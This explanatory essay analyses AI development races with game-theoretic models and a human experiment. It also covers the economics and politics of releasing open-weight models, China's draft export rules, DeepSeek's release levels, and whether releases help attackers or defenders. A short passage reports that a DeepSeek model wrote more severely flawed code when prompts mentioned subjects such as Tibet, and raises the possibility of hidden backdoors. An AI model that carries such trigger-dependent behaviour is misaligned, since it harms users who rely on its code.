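Better monitoring can make matters worse before it helps. If a company will soon find out that its rival has stopped, it can wait for the rival to go first. The rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. Each company expects the other to follow its example promptly only when detection is fast enough. So a slightly better reporting system may not help much if companies still doubt one another's intentions.

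### How the prize and the number of laboratories matter

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among three companies during a takeoff period. The period begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at one company destroys the final value of all three.

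In Gan's baseline, the companies spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that companies choose to race at that speed. The calculation therefore gives conditions that could explain such a fast race, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

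Each company gains more from speed than the group does. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, which for small risks is about the same as the chance of catastrophe. The group would accept another month whenever *V* is at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A racing company requires

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is larger than *r* because a company counts only its own share of the extra danger. The second is what it would gain by taking the prize from its rivals. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 50%, the requirement is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. This is 33 times what the group would require.

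The main results are these:

| Case | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

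A company that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as a rule that binds everyone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

In the example above, Fudenberg and Koh find that all-out racing stops being stable at far lower risks than these. The results differ partly because Gan's companies commit to a fixed research share at the start, so none can reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival that speeds up. Gan therefore probably understates what companies could achieve by watching one another. But real companies may not be able to observe or trust one another enough for this to work.

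Coordination also removes less risk when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In both cases, safety knowledge grows steadily with time, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If time brought no safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the companies down.

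More companies raise the total risk in these calculations, but the effect on each company is less certain. The results above assume that adding companies creates no extra danger if the pace stays the same. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as the number grows, although the total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan summarises, dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The two models have similar results but different mechanisms, since Gan gives every new company its own computing power.

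Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which asks companies to audit their safety but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. But if the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by moving faster. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower it to 4%. A fall of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit from a voluntary agreement, but the Accord does not require companies to increase their safety research by any set amount.

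### How people behave in a laboratory race

All these models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests well. Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI systems as players. In each round, each player chooses between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and also gives a larger immediate reward. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level.

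The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. The loser keeps the small payments from each round and faces no such risk.

The rules strongly reward occasional unsafe play. In a nine-round game, two players who always play safe each get 59 points. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%. A player who plays unsafe in every round against a safe opponent can expect only 49 points at a maximum risk of 60%.

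Domingos and Han's planned comparison of the 60% and 90% conditions found no clear difference in how people played, possibly in part because the reward for a single unsafe round changed little between them. Further analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts most weight on the player's position in the race. It also cautions that all three patterns are more likely to be chance findings because the analysis was exploratory.

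The results fit the idea that followers take more risks, but they are weak evidence about AI companies. The game was short, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. An AI disaster could also hurt rivals and the public, and companies have to consider their boards, regulators and reputations. Still, the effect of the first move suggests that a race that starts carelessly may stay careless even if the incentives do not change.

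AI systems do not yet seem to be good substitutes for people in such experiments. Pham and colleagues tested seven models and found that they responded very differently to risk, rivals and position. Some could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the game or calculate its payoffs. Their choices also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words.

### Why sharing designs could remove the chance to pause

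Openness during the race affects several of these conditions. Sharing algorithms and code makes developers' capabilities more alike, which resembles lowering μ in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the two-team race with maximum enmity, lowering μ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when both teams know both capabilities, and from 0% to 50% when neither team knows any capability, even its own.

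Suppose, as Bostrom did, that designing, building and testing a way to control an advanced AI takes six months, and that this work can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would lose the race if it paused to do so, possibly to someone less careful. It might decide that going ahead with its own imperfect system is safer.

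A small lead also makes it hard to accept a safer system that performs worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large advantage in technology or computing power could use it without falling behind. Researchers might later find a method that was both safe and fast, but a developer with close rivals could not wait for it.

Openness would also increase the number of developers who might refuse to wait. As an invented example, suppose each developer near the frontier has a 90% chance of holding back until its system is safe, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them hold back is 81% with two developers but only 35% with ten, so a pause becomes more fragile as more developers become able to break it.

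Openness would do the most harm where one group is clearly ahead and willing to use its lead for safety. Among the top American companies, where a two-month lead is typical, a leader that stopped for six months would already fall four months behind, so sharing designs among them would change little. A developer with an eight-month lead over Chinese or open-weight rivals could spend six months on control work and still be two months ahead, but publishing its design could remove that margin.

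### Why complete openness might slow the race

Gan considers an ideal case and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If every company immediately publishes every capability finding, all of them work from the same frontier. A company that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself, so it cannot improve its chance of winning. It also has to count all the danger its research creates. Each company then weighs delay as the group would, and the race slows to the pace of the common rule.

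The result depends on how complete the sharing is. If companies publish their findings after a delay, the first to make a discovery has a head start until it publishes. With Gan's figures, a six-month head start raises a company's chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to about 44%. Private research would also bring back part of the contest, because a company could add one secret improvement to everything the others had published and be ahead of all of them.

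Gan's model leaves out a further problem caused by foreign rivals. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies could use the shared work while keeping their own secret. An open-source rule covering only one country might therefore calm the domestic race but make the international one closer.

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about whether one developer can still take the last step and keep the advantage. Bostrom considers a race where this is possible, while Gan's ideal assumes it is not. Current practice is much closer to Bostrom's case, because even developers that publish weights usually keep part of the design private. A partial release can bring rivals closer together while preserving the reward for getting ahead, which is probably the most dangerous combination in these models.

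### What openness could add to safety

The strongest reason to share something is that it makes everyone's systems safer without making them much more capable. Bostrom thought that developers should share safety techniques and information about risks, as long as this did not reveal too much else. The later models support this view. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In Gan's, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 66%, even after companies use some of the gain to move faster. But it is hard to decide what counts as a safety technique, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

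Outsiders may be especially useful for finding dangers. A developer soon learns if it has overestimated its model's abilities, because the model fails tests or customers complain, but it may not learn that it has overestimated the model's safety until something goes wrong. Independent researchers are less likely to share the developer's optimism, and Bostrom suggested that those who want to help the public would tend to work on safety. But he added that an unusually careful developer might, by opening its project, bring in people who cared less about safety than its own staff.

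Outside assessors can do much of this scrutiny without a public design, by testing a model through hosted access or examining the weights under a confidentiality agreement. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about a project's goals, plans and safety work more than about its code. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help governments prepare but might also intensify the race.

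Some supporters of openness hope that many AI systems in different hands would keep one another in check. But if those systems shared a design, they could all have the same flaw and fail together. Several secret projects might produce more varied systems, although fewer developers would probably reach the frontier. Bostrom left open what the overall effect would be.

Finally, openness could reduce how much a developer loses when a rival wins. A developer that expects to share in the benefits of a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity. When all developers know everyone's capabilities, the risk depends only on the ratio of the spread of capabilities (μ) to enmity (*e*), so halving enmity exactly offsets the added risk from halving the spread. In Gan's model, cutting the prize's share of the industry's value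 from 50% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

Developers could reduce the prize for winning without publishing their designs, for example by owning shares in one another or promising to divide the gains. The leader would still be able to pause. If a developer instead promises openness but can return to secrecy when the race becomes dangerous, its rivals cannot count on sharing the benefits. With a binding promise, the developer may have to publish when publication does the most harm.

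### Which conclusions hold when the assumptions change

The effect of the prize is the most reliable result. It appears whether teams choose once or can respond to each other, and whether the disaster can come from anyone or only from the winner. Tan's model of two states led to the same conclusion. The human experiment did not test this because it kept the prize fixed.

Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides them. Emery and colleagues found this for most of the values they tried. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. Additional competitors usually increase the risk too, but the exceptions are large enough that merging companies would not always reduce it. A merger would also concentrate power.

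The claim that information about rivals is dangerous is much less reliable. Companies can start to rush when they learn that a rival is close, but news that a rival has slowed down can also make it possible for them to stop. A useful agreement might therefore reveal whether companies were keeping to an agreed limit on the speed of development, without revealing exactly how good their unreleased models were. Nobody has shown that inspectors could check the first without learning the second, since a company's computing records might reveal both.

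The case against sharing designs during the race is fairly strong when the sharing is partial and one developer has a useful lead. It is weaker when the leaders are already level, or when the developers would divide the benefits whoever won. It also depends on the leader using extra time for safety, which a developer worried mainly about profit might not do. In Gan's model, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so a leader could save its extra time for when it would help most.

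## Who would release a winning design, and who would gain

A developer that had already won the race could publish its design without making the race closer, but it would have more to lose than anyone else. The companies that publish their strongest models today are mostly trying to catch up, and publishing brings them users and puts pressure on the leaders' prices. Some of these companies became more cautious in late 2026 as their models improved, which suggests that a winner would probably not publish its design.

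### Why followers publish and leaders hold back

Publishing the weights costs a developer some of its sales, because customers can run the model themselves or buy access from a cheaper host. This loss can make a release very expensive for a leader but still worthwhile for a follower. In a hypothetical case, a release costs any developer 60% of its revenue from the model and brings in $1 billion of other business. A leader that earns $10 billion from its model loses $6 billion to gain $1 billion, while a follower that earns $500 million loses $300 million and gains the same $1 billion.

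The other business often comes from something the developer sells alongside the model. Bostrom's example is a software firm that gives away a program to sell technical support for it. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected developers who ran open Qwen models on their own machines to rent cloud computing for larger jobs. By January 2026, users had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud products at least doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. Much of that growth would probably have happened anyway, since demand for AI rose everywhere.

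A popular open model can also become a standard. Programmers write tools for it and publish adapted versions, which makes the same company's next model easier to adopt. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that Hugging Face holds 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models.

Chinese companies have further reasons to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how a release could attract investors and staff. A company with few chips struggles to serve customers while it trains its next model, and an open release lets other companies' data centres serve some of them. Foreign customers who would not send their data to China can run the model in their own countries. The free alternative also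 makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

Meta fits this pattern. It was behind OpenAI and Google when it gave away its Llama models, and it earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) defended open source as a way to give people expensive technology for free and level the playing field. Meta became less open as it spent heavily to return to the frontier. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its comeback model of April 2026, though it has not given up open releases altogether.

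OpenAI led in closed models but had not published the weights of a language model since 2019. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's plan for a more open model as a change of strategy after the releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, and two days later it released the stronger GPT-5 without publishing its weights. The open models could compete with the Chinese ones without taking many customers from GPT-5.

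DeepSeek gives a less commercial reason. In a guide to its models, it calls itself a research team that wants to promote "technological inclusivity" through openness. It may well mean this, but it has never been far enough ahead to earn the income that a winner would give up by releasing its design.

A winner would give up much more by releasing its design. Bostrom points out that being the only owner of an idea can be profitable even briefly, because the owner can trade on knowing what has become possible before anyone else does. The sole owner of transformative AI could do this in almost every market, and might also gain military or political power. A government would have even less reason to publish, since it does not need to attract customers and would be arming its rivals.

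The runner-up is therefore more likely than the winner to release an open design close to the winning one. If it could no longer win, it might publish its own system to stop the winner from gaining a monopoly. At the present pace, the public might wait only a few months for it, unless the winner used those months to stop the runner-up.

### Alibaba and the Chinese export rules

Alibaba has changed its policy on releasing the weights of its best models twice since the summer of 2026. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba had offered its most capable models, the Max line, only as a hosted service since January 2025, while publishing the weights of smaller ones. In August 2026 it decided to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Quartz (2026) called this Alibaba's first open release on that scale. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026),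 the next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November without weights, but Alibaba promised smaller open models soon.

Alibaba had commercial reasons to hold back. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company claimed that Qwen4-Max rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A model that good could earn more from paying customers, and Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. But it released the model one day after the Chinese government stopped taking comments on new export rules, so regulation may also have been a reason.

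China's commerce and science ministries had published the draft rules on 16 October. They would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights and other core technology if the model met any one of three conditions:

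- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would cover large or highly ranked models only if their developers trained them on "important data". Chinese regulators define this as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

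By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the computing limit, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranking condition could also cover smaller models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was the most-used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release on 17 October, according to the safety group Fangcun AI in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

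The draft is not a general ban on open weights. Its outright ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's promise of automatic licences for open-source development, which would let companies go ahead with exports once they had registered them. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps and hosted services, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

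Even so, the rules would give Beijing more control over releases. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries finish their work, which gives officials advance notice. Even if the government grants licences automatically, it could later stop granting them. ChinaTalk noted that companies had a reason to publish their largest models before the rules became final, but Alibaba did not do this with Qwen4-Max.

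Developers have also begun to change the models they release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some cyberattack abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told them that removing the related material from the training data was cheap and useful but could not eliminate the risk.

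### DeepSeek's conditions for public download

On 3 December DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on when to release weights. The summary restated the company's commitment to open weights but set conditions for the strongest models. It was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

DeepSeek planned to rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It would test any model it meant to publish with the safeguards of its online service switched off, because people who download the weights do not get those safeguards. The three levels, as 凤凰网 and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe them, are these:

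| Level | The model's ability in one area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A study of whether the model could cross set danger limits, strict safeguards and formal approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
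| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient margin of safety |

An internal ethics committee would have to approve any open release from L2 upwards, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

The levels rate a model relative to other models, so a rival's release can change a model's level. Suppose DeepSeek rates an unreleased model L2 for cyberattacks in March, and Moonshot publishes a stronger one in June. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only routine evaluation, although it is as dangerous as before. This is partly reasonable, because one more copy of an ability that is already public adds little harm. But if several companies followed the same rule, a release by the least cautious one would relax the limits for all of them.

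The policy would matter most if DeepSeek, the company best known for open models, won the race. Its model would then be at L3 in at least some areas, and DeepSeek would start from a presumption against publishing it. Its promise of openness would therefore apply mainly while it was behind.

The Chinese government has not settled its position. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster argues that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights but has so far judged the risk acceptable. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since the government watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a growing threat from cyberattacks could change their view of the risk.

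### What a download is worth without chips

Anyone may download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters. OpenAI stored most of them in about four bits each, so they take up roughly 60 gigabytes and fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A university department could afford such a chip. The smaller version runs on a good laptop.

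Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many. At four bits each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so storing them alone would require 18 such chips. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips. At $35,000 each, roughly the price of the chips in xAI's Colossus, those would cost about $2.2 million. Most people who use Kimi K3 will therefore pay a hosting company and share its machines with other customers. A hospital with confidential records or a government that fears losing access may still want to buy its own chips.

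Even actors that can both run a model may gain very different amounts from it. Suppose two of them download the same weights, and one has a hundred times as many chips as the other. Each set of 64 chips runs 100 copies of the model at once, and each copy earns $16,000 a year after costs:

| | Large actor | Small actor |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 64,000 | 640 |
| Copies running at once | 100,000 | 1,000 |
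| Profit per year | $1.6 billion | $16 million |
| New chips that one year's profit buys | About 46,000 | About 460 |

Sharing the weights gives both actors the same profit per chip, so if both spend their profits on chips, each actor's stock of chips grows by about 71% in a year. The large actor still has a hundred times as many chips as the small one, but the difference between them grows from about 63,000 chips to nearly 109,000.

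The large actor's advantage in research might be smaller. Suppose the small actor needs a year to finish a project. If the work divides perfectly among the copies, the large actor finishes it in less than four days. If a tenth of the year goes on steps that more copies cannot speed up, such as waiting for one long experiment, the large actor needs about 40 days. That makes it about nine times as fast as the small actor instead of a hundred times, although it can also run many other projects at once.

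The small actor is still much better off with the weights than without them. It can use its 1,000 copies for the most valuable work, while the large actor has to find profitable uses for 100,000, so their incomes may differ by less than a hundredfold. Some jobs, such as diagnosing a rare disease, need only one good copy.

The two actors' models stay equal only until one actor improves its own. The large actor will probably do this first because it can run more experiments. If it keeps the new version private, it will have both the better model and nearly all the chips. A single release therefore does much less to keep the actors equal than a lasting commitment to publish each successor.

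### Who gains from an open release

Users gain most directly, through lower prices. Suppose it costs $1 in computing to produce a million tokens (fragments of words), and the only seller charges $10. If the developer publishes the weights and competing hosts bring the price down to $1.20, a hospital that uses 5 billion tokens a year pays $6,000 instead of $50,000. The developer loses $45,000 in profit, of which the hospital saves $44,000 and the host gets $1,000. Clinics that could not afford the old price also gain.

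The Manhattan Institute attributes the popularity of Chinese models largely to this kind of competition. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025. Chinese laboratories as a whole had more than 45% by April 2026 and about 73% by early December. On Hugging Face, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models.

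These figures overstate how widely people have adopted Chinese models. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily and often choose the cheapest. Most large companies buy directly from American developers or through American cloud services, where Chinese models are much less common, according to The Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*. Open release has changed what programmers use more than what the public uses. Downloads of DeepSeek's consumer app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026.

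Chip owners gain from an open release because every copy of the free model needs hardware. If anyone can have the model, chips become the scarce resource, and their owners can charge more while supply is short. Amazon and Microsoft can sell access to a Chinese model without having paid to train it. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a Chinese release can bring a good deal of business to the United States.

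Open release gives countries without a frontier developer some independence. Indian companies that run DeepSeek or Qwen models on their own machines can't lose them overnight, the way Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 in June. But they still need imported chips, and a foreign company or government decides whether they get the next version. Shivam expects the Chinese draft rules to make access to new versions less certain.

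Users also get any behavior the developer trained into the model. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The institute, which wants American models to replace Chinese ones, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state, but users have no reliable way to rule one out.

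An open release gives rival laboratories ideas and a free starting point for their own models. Some of the largest American open models of 2026 began as Chinese ones. Laboratories that sell closed models also have to compete with the free product, so a release can hurt their sales even as it helps their researchers.

Criminals would gain a model that no company can stop them from using. Ding and Anderson cite CrowdStrike researchers who say hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. However, defenders can download the same model.

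If AI did most jobs, a free model would make many services cheaper for people who depend on wages, but it would not replace their lost pay. More of the income would go to the owners of chips, power plants and land, even though open release would let more people use AI. Bostrom thought that free software could make living standards somewhat more equal, but he noted that it often helps skilled users most.

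### The political case for openness

Elon Musk's 2015 case for giving AI to as many people as possible was more about power than income. Publishing the winning design ends the winner's monopoly on the software. But even if everyone has AI, one owner can have a hundred times as much of it as another, as in the example of the two actors with equal weights.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that if people come to learn about the world mainly through AI assistants, it would be dangerous for a few companies to control them all. A democracy needs more than a few newspapers for the same reason. With open models, people in any country could build assistants that speak their languages and reflect their values.

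LeCun's argument depends less on equal computing power than Musk's does, because adapting a model takes far fewer chips than training one. But an adapted model may keep the opinions of the original. In tests by the US government's CAISI, DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as American models, even when the testers ran them from downloaded weights. Variety among assistants therefore requires several independent base models, or users who can retrain one thoroughly.

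The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel would go further and have an open, decentralised community build AGI. Koetsier's *Global Superintelligence Arms Race* reports that Goertzel believes AGI is a couple of years away and too valuable for anyone to stop, so what matters is who controls it. Goertzel admits that openness makes misuse easier. Unless the volunteers found a much more efficient method, they would also have to compete on computing power with companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips.

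Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. He says the value of this depends on whose wishes would otherwise prevail. But he argues that openness also makes a singleton (a single coordinated authority) less likely, and that some dangers may require one.

His main example is a technology that makes attack easy and defence very hard, such as an engineered microbe that destroys the natural environment. Suppose each actor that can make it has a 1% chance of releasing it in a given year, through malice, blackmail or accident. The chance that at least one does so is about 5% a year with five such actors and about 63% with 100. A single authority could keep the technology out of circulation. A few governments might agree on a ban, but thousands of independent groups almost certainly could not.

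Bostrom also gives the example of digital minds, AI systems whose welfare might matter morally. Their owners would profit from making more copies until the last one earned only enough to pay for its chips and electricity. The copies might then live badly. A country that passed laws to protect them could lose the business to one that did not, because software moves across borders far more easily than people do.

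Some supporters of openness imagine that many competing AI systems would try to win people's favour, as companies try to win customers. Bostrom replies that companies behave this way partly because a state enforces the law. He thinks that without a state stronger than the AI systems, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to hope that a powerful ally would protect them.

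A singleton could also become a tyranny that nobody outside it could resist and its subjects could not flee. Several powers can sometimes control a technology by treaty while staying independent. People will worry more about having too many independent actors than about a monopoly if they expect AI to create weapons with no affordable defence, and the reverse if they expect defences to keep up.

Bostrom's warning barely applies to publishing today's weaker models, because they do not give their users a weapon of that kind. Musk's argument is most persuasive when one developer is about to get far ahead of the rest, but that developer would have the least reason to publish.

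### Other ways to share the gains

A winner could share much of the benefit without publishing the design. It could sell hosted access cheaply around the world and still control how customers used the system. A government could require fair prices and equal treatment of customers, as many do for electricity companies. Users would get most of the practical benefits, but they would depend on the winner's goodwill and on the government that regulates it. Hosted access therefore does more to spread wealth than to address Musk's worry about power.

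The Manhattan Institute proposes delayed release. American laboratories have asked Congress to protect them from competition law when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent experts had assessed the risks. Businesses could then plan around American open models, which now appear irregularly.

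If the best open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, an American model whose weights were released a year after its launch would be about six months behind the open models it was meant to replace. With a shorter delay, the laboratories would lose more sales and reveal more of their methods. The institute concedes that few models would be good enough to compete, safe enough to publish and free of the companies' secrets. A laboratory about to win could also give up the legal protection and keep its model private.

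Bostrom identified a wider drawback of rules that require openness. Companies invest in research partly because they expect to be the only ones profiting from it for a time. If a rule removes that profit, they may invest less, and slower progress could harm the public more than cheaper access helps it. This is less of a problem when a company chooses to publish. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count slower progress in the rule's favour.

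A public stake in the winning company would share its profits but leave the design private. If the company made $200 billion a year in profit and paid all of it to shareholders, the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed with the US government would bring in $10 billion a year, or about $29 for each American. The 50% stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would bring in about $290 each. If AI transformed the economy and annual profit rose to $5 trillion, the two stakes would pay about $735 and $7,350 per person. Nobody outside the United States would receive any of this unless the fund had foreign members.

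A leader could also trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The paper's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Other causes contributed to this restraint, such as American promises to defend allies, and critics of the treaty think civilian help has sometimes spread knowledge useful for weapons.

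Stafford and Trager explain why paying a follower to stop racing would often fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays a lump sum, the follower can take it and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. In some versions of the model, the bargain holds even if neither side can observe the other perfectly.

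When the rewards for winning are high and early advances are already valuable, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. A follower that is almost level may prefer to try to win, and one that is far behind cannot threaten the leader enough to get a good offer. China's lag of several months might fall in the middle, but the model measures the gap in units of knowledge and does not convert them into months.

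The treaty's bargain would be harder to copy for AI. A nuclear power station is very different from a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas the same AI model can be used to design medicines and plan cyberattacks. A leader might therefore prefer to share finished results, such as new drugs, and keep the model. But by Stafford and Trager's reasoning, this would fail in the same way as money, because a follower that received only the drugs would fall further behind in AI and lose its power to hold the leader to the agreement.

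## Whether release helps defenders or attackers

Both defenders and attackers can download a published model. Supporters of open release argue that many independent users will find and repair more weaknesses than one company could. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) presents the opposing argument that a defender has to guard every way in while an attacker needs only one, and that nobody can recall published weights. It cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

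Both arguments leave out what people would have without the release. Some attackers and some defenders could get a similar model elsewhere within months, so the effect of withholding a model depends on which attackers and defenders it delays.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, often have none of these options. Casual attackers would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get.

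Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (an average wait of about 13 months) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). Commey then adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, discounting later years at rate ρ, which gives λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

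A government deciding whether to allow a release may care more about a particular date. After *t* years of restriction, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*). A release at the start would have given it the model for certain, so the release adds e^(−λ*t*) of the model's full value to that group. After one year, the baseline gives these results:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Share of the model's value that release adds |
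|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Almost none | Almost 100% |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, but it adds most to casual attackers, because restriction had shut them out almost completely. Sophisticated adversaries can gain more than defenders if they are much slower to find substitutes. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at only 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Adversaries can also gain more even if they find substitutes faster, provided the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

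Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. His argument is convincing for a model that others have nearly matched, but much less so for a winning design, which by definition has no close substitute. If adversaries would need five years on average to match the winner, publication would give them 82% of the design's value at the end of the first year, instead of 39%. The further ahead a developer is, the more publishing its design helps everyone, including attackers.

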